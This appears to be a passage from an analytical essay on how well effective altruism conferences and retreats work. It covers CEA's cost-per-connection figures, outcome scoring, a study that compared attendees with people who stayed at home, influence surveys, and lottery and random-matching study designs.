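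It also leaves out learning. In *How do attendees get value from EA community-building events?*, Rodriguez (2023) sorted about 500 survey responses by the kind of benefit people described. Learning about careers, causes and ideas came up more often than connections, even though the survey had asked about connections directly. He still thought organisers should probably concentrate on connections, because people can learn about careers online but have few other chances to meet.

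### Five conferences and seven retreats

CEA used the same survey responses to make the most detailed public comparison of two kinds of event. It compared EAGx conferences from the second half of 2022 with seven small retreats it had funded, mostly for people who organise effective altruism groups. Attendees answered three to eight months after their event. The cost figures include staff and organisers' time.

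| | Conferences | Retreats |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $3.14 million | $203,000 |
| Attendees | 3,568 | 129 |
| Cost per person | $880 | $1,573 |
| New connections per person | 7.1 | 6.8 |
| Share of the value expected without CEA's support | 16% | 35% |
| Cost per connection | $152 | $310 |
| Cost per useful connection | $378 | $797 |

The cost per connection depends on the total cost *C*, the number of attendees *n*, the connections per person *k*, and the share *a* of the value that would have arisen without CEA's support:

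cost per connection = C / (n × k × (1 − a))

The 3,568 people at the conferences made an average of 7.1 connections each, or about 25,300 in total. Removing 16% leaves about 21,300, at a cost of $148 each. CEA calculated this event by event and got 20,667 connections, or $152 each. For the retreats, using overall averages gives $356 per connection instead of CEA's $310, which suggests that the seven retreats differed a lot from each other.

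The analyst, who ran both programmes, combined three measures and estimated that the conferences were about 1.8 times as cost-effective as the retreats. He was about 75% confident that the conferences were more cost-effective, and thought the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.7 to 3. People made about as many connections at a retreat as at a conference, so nearly all of the difference comes from the cost per person.

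### Testing the cost per connection

The 16% and 35% are estimates of what would have happened without CEA's support, based on organisers' answers about whether they would have found money elsewhere. They don't account for people who met at a conference but would have met somewhere else that year. If a quarter of connections would have happened anyway, the cost per connection rises to $203 for conferences, from $152, and to $413 for retreats. Conferences would still be cheaper per connection. For the two to cost the same, about half of the conference connections would have to have happened anyway, and none of the retreat connections.

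Other funders should leave out the adjustment for CEA's support. The adjustment lowers the retreats' score partly because another donor might have paid for them, which is no reason for that donor to prefer a conference. If both kinds of event were equally likely to happen without CEA, the conferences' overall advantage would fall from 1.8 to 1.5.

CEA's published averages almost certainly include an online conference, EAGxVirtual, even though the five conferences it names were all held in person. CEA gives 7.1 connections per person in the main comparison, but elsewhere it gives 7.8 for in-person conferences and 3.7 for EAGxVirtual. Five events at 7.8 and one at 3.7 average 7.1. The same check works for useful connections, where five events at 3.3 and one at 1.5 average 3.0.

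The totals probably include online attendance too. If all 3,568 attendees had been there in person, the in-person averages would give 13% more connections than CEA reports, and the gap is wider for the other two measures. The totals make sense if between a fifth and a third of attendees were online, although lower results at the largest conferences could also explain them. If a quarter were online, at $50 to $80 each, the in-person conferences cost about $1,150 per person and about $176 per connection. The cost per connection is still well below $310, but the gap in cost per person is much smaller than it first appears.

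The retreats were also unusually expensive. A member of EA Netherlands reported that four of its short retreats produced 4.6 connections per person, and that the most expensive of the first three cost €260 per person. That is at most about €57 per connection for those three, not counting staff time. The argument resumed in December 2025, when *Against (most) community retreats* used CEA's comparison to argue for one-day events with 60 to 200 people. Readers replied that other retreats cost much less. Typical grants for group retreats were about $137 per person for university groups and $214 for city and national ones, and a French retreat for 65 people cost €156 per person.

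The CEA analyst answered that conferences had also become cheaper. He still thought the results per person were often similar, and advised organisers to watch the cost per attendee. By that measure, a retreat at $214 per attendee would now be a better choice than the average EAGx of 2024, which cost $580. The comparison therefore doesn't show that conferences are better than retreats. An organiser who wants people to meet should first find out which is cheaper per person locally.

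### Putting a value on a new job

CEA also tried to measure what people did after the events. The analyst read every written answer and gave it points:

- 50 for starting a project in one of effective altruism's cause areas
- 20 for getting a job, internship or full-time grant at an organisation connected with the movement
- 10 for moving to one of those cause areas
- 5 for meeting a future collaborator
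- 1 for meeting someone who made the attendee take an opportunity or cause more seriously

He gave fewer points if the attendee thought the same thing might have happened without the event. This is a better test than the one for connections because it is about the outcome itself. One attendee of the Singapore conference, for example, said they would otherwise never have received funding for independent alignment research. Someone who had only met "a like-minded EA" received no points.

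On this measure, a point cost $1,219 at the conferences and $1,711 at the retreats, only 1.4 times as much. Even this difference depends on the scoring scale. When a reader suggested compressing the scale, the analyst reduced all 18 scores above 5 to 5. The costs became $1,639 and $1,724, which he thought was probably not a significant difference.

All 18 of those high scores came from conference attendees, but so did 90% of the responses. If people at both kinds of event were equally likely to have a major success, there would be about a 15% chance that none of the 18 came from a retreat. Too few people from retreats responded to show how often retreats lead to new jobs or projects. The event with the highest average score was a retreat for organisers of longtermist groups (longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority).

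The top three stories at each event also made up 20–55% of its scored value. Roughly one attendee in seven answered the survey, and the analyst scaled the results up to everyone who came. A single project worth 50 points would therefore count for about 350, compared with about 2,600 for all the conferences together. One more or one fewer reply could noticeably change the result.

One person did all the scoring, knew which event each answer came from, and said he might give different scores if he did it again. Adding a second scorer who didn't know the event would be an easy improvement. One reader also pointed out that organisers who want a grant and know that a project counts 50 times as much as a change of mind will design events to start projects, whether or not the projects are good.

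Another reader argued against relying only on major successes, because they may be too rare to predict future results. Aircraft crashes matter far more than near misses, but they are so rare that near misses may be the better guide to future crashes. Similarly, an organiser whose event leads to one new start-up may have been lucky, while thirty useful introductions are more likely to happen again next year.

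### The online conference

EAGxVirtual cost about a tenth as much per person as the in-person conferences, and produced about half as many connections and just over a third as many points. Judged only on cost, it was easily the best event CEA ran in those six months.

The result shows that dividing value by cost can make an event look excellent when it achieves very little but costs almost nothing. One charity held an online conference for 75 people for $200, less than $3 each, which no in-person event can match. But the charity's director knew hardly anyone who thought the online format was any good.

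The calculation also leaves out the value of attendees' time. One reader guessed that a virtual conference takes about half as much of each person's time as one in person. If so, the two formats produce about the same number of connections per hour attendees spend. A student with a free weekend may do best online, but a senior researcher whose time matters more than the expense has less reason to prefer it.

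### A comparison with people who stayed at home

The organisers of EAGxAustralia 2023 used a stronger method than asking people what the event had done for them. They gave attendees and non-attendees the same survey around the time of the conference and again six months later. They reached most of the non-attendees through a mailing list. They then compared how the two groups had changed, as Campos and her co-authors did for the cancelled political science conference. The final sample was 38 attendees and 40 non-attendees.

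The organisers found no convincing difference between the two groups on 20 measures, including reading, volunteering, attending events and applying for jobs. Only donations changed differently, and the organisers thought this was mainly because some people give once a year. For most measures, they could rule out effects larger than about 20%.

One question, almost the same as CEA's test for a connection, asked how many people in the effective altruism community the respondent knew well enough to ask for a favour. Attendees started with an average of about 13. If each had gained seven or eight connections and kept them, the average would have risen by more than half, but the organisers found no significant change. Perhaps the new contacts faded, or people stopped counting older ones. Either way, this is a good reason not to treat reported connections as a lasting addition to someone's network.

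The study was too small to detect modest effects. A survey researcher calculated that it had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it seemed to observe, and that an 80% chance would take about 200 people in each group. The study's questions were mostly about how involved people were in the movement, such as whether they read about it and attended events, so they were poor at detecting changes in what already involved people did. One commenter, for example, was already donating half their income and writing about effective altruism before they switched to running a biosecurity team, which they believe does far more good.

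CEA's events team replied that it aims for a few large career changes, which an average over 38 people would probably miss. The objection is fair, but it makes CEA's case depend on rare successes, which its own surveys measure least reliably. The study still counts against the common claim that conferences make most attendees more committed. A randomised trial of a half-day workshop for health professionals gave a similar result. Participants knew more six months later but had not changed how they looked for evidence.

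### Asking people what brought them into the field

Funders can also ask people who already do useful work what led them to it, as Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) did in 2020. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* reports on up to 217 respondents, most of them involved or interested in work to improve the long-term future. They named the influences that had most increased the good they expected to do, and rated 34 organisations, authors and discussion groups.

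CEA and the careers charity 80,000 Hours were among the most influential organisations. According to Open Philanthropy, most of CEA's points came from the EA Global and EAGx conferences. This is better evidence that conferences help than a satisfaction score, because respondents were looking back on their whole careers rather than rating an event they had just attended. But no single influence received more than 10% of the points, so conferences were only one of many things that helped.

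Credit is hard to divide in such surveys. When respondents named their most important influences, specific people got about 30% of the credit that Open Philanthropy could assign to a person, organisation, publication or group. Someone who met a mentor at EA Global might name the mentor, the conference or CEA. The results also depend on how much weight each respondent gets. OpenAI did much better in Open Philanthropy's weighted results because OpenAI's employees tended to have high weights and to credit their employer.

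The larger problem is that Open Philanthropy invited people it or its advisers already considered promising, so the survey consists mainly of success stories. It can't show how many people attended the same conferences and left the field, or how many people the conferences discouraged. Most of the influences it recorded also date from about 2015 to 2018, when the field was much smaller.

Open Philanthropy ran a similar survey in 2023. Coefficient Giving's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* uses the two surveys to argue that earlier efforts to bring people into AI safety had large and predictable effects on those now working in the field. The writer works for the team that funds such efforts, and the surveys have no comparison group, so "predictable" seems too strong.

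Other surveys are also biased towards whatever their respondents already use. In the 2022 user survey by 80,000 Hours, 61% named 80,000 Hours as the greatest influence on their careers and 7% named CEA, as one would expect given that 80,000 Hours recruited the respondents. The comparison between CEA's programmes is more useful. More people called the EA Forum influential (64%) than EA Global (44%), but when respondents had to choose the most influential, 48% picked EA Global and 25% the Forum. The samples were small, but the answers suggest that EA Global matters more to the people it reaches.

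The number of people a programme reaches explains a lot of these results. In EA Survey data posted in reply to Rodriguez, the number of people who had recently used a programme correlated strongly (0.8) with the number who called it one of their most important influences. So a workshop for 40 people will come near the bottom of almost any such list, even if it changed the careers of half of them. Funders should divide the number of people who credit an event by the number who attended it.

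### What organisers measured in 2025 and 2026

Recent evaluations still mostly count participation. *CEA is growing again* (February 2026) reports that the number of people using CEA's programmes rose by 20–25% in 2025. It places everyone who attends EA Global in a group that is "starting to pursue substantial actions", because the conference selects for such people. This is a reasonable way to track an audience, but it counts attendance as progress before attendees have done anything differently.

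One CEA measure goes further, estimating how many recent users of its programmes hold jobs it considers high-impact. The figure rose from about 2,250 in 2024 to about 2,700 in 2025, though the 2025 figure is partly an extrapolation because CEA lost access to the data in November. The measure also leaves out donations and less obvious jobs, and many of these people might have the same jobs if they had never used a CEA programme. A new staff member is working on how to evaluate career changes and donations.

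Local organisers have made progress on smaller questions. Herbert judged EAGxAmsterdam 2025 partly by how many people pledged to donate, which is at least a commitment. Hutton and Loughhead worked out that LinkedIn advertising brought in seven people who would not otherwise have come to their conference, at about A$160 each. Organisers of AI safety events could easily calculate the cost of attracting security engineers or academics in the same way, though they would still need to find out what those people did afterwards.

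Organisers also need to count their own time. EA France's *EA Summit 2025 Paris retrospective* reports that the summit took roughly 25% more staff time than planned, with work continuing well after the event. An evaluation that leaves out this later work understates the resources the event used.

### A better study

An organiser could learn much more by planning the evaluation before opening applications. They would use the application form to ask people about their current job, projects and collaborators, and what they expect to do in the next year. Twelve months after the event, the organiser would ask the same questions and check the answers against public records such as papers, grants and staff pages. Public records also cover people who don't reply, so the results depend less on the most enthusiastic attendees.

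To get more replies, the Australian organisers suggest making the first survey part of registration and refunding some of the ticket price to anyone who completes the second. CEA also runs follow-up surveys and has found that many of the plans people reported at the end of an event came to nothing. An organiser who measures this once can use the result to correct later surveys. For example, if only four in ten planned collaborations exist a year later, the organiser can count only 40% of those planned at the next event.

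A follow-up alone can't show what would have happened without the event, so the organiser could also compare attendees with applicants who only just missed admission. The fairest way is to admit everyone who is clearly suitable, reject everyone who clearly isn't, and draw lots among the rest for the remaining places. Later differences between those who won and lost the lottery are then probably due to the event, because chance decided which of them attended. Applicants should know about the lottery in advance, and those who lose could be guaranteed a place once the year is over.

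The groups have to be large enough. If 10% of the people who lose the lottery and 20% of those who win change jobs or start a project within a year, a study would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 30 in each group, as the Australian organisers suggested, the chance is only about one in five. Few AI safety events have 400 borderline applicants, so several organisers would have to use the same questions and combine their results.

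A lottery among borderline applicants measures the gathering's effect only on them, and they may gain more or less than other attendees. The difference between those admitted and those turned away also includes any harm from rejection, because a disappointed applicant may lose interest in the field. The organiser can partly check for this by following people who were admitted but couldn't come, though they may have less money or time than those who did.

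Random matching avoids turning anyone away. The organiser would use application forms to list, say, ten people each attendee should meet, then book one-on-one meetings with five of them, chosen at random. The other five are the comparison group, since they are equally suitable and at the same event. A year later, the organiser would ask how many pairs in each group had worked together, recommended each other for a job or commented on each other's research.

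This comparison works at smaller events because each person belongs to several pairs. If 3% of the booked pairs later work together, compared with 1% of the others, the organiser needs about 760 pairs in each group to detect the difference. A workshop with 300 people and five booked meetings each has 750 booked pairs. The organiser actually needs somewhat more than 760, because pairs that share a person are not independent. Some unbooked pairs will also meet on their own, which makes the booked meetings look less useful than they were. The organiser should still compare the groups as originally drawn, since people who keep an appointment may differ from those who skip it.

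A large conference could use random matching to measure the value of introductions and a lottery to measure the value of attending at all. The Australian study cost about A$10,000, including roughly 100 hours of work, and its organisers cite a guideline of spending about 10% of a programme's budget on evaluation. The organiser of a workshop with 40 guests would learn almost nothing from a lottery. It would be better to spend the money on phoning all 40 a year later and asking what they would have done if the workshop had been cancelled.
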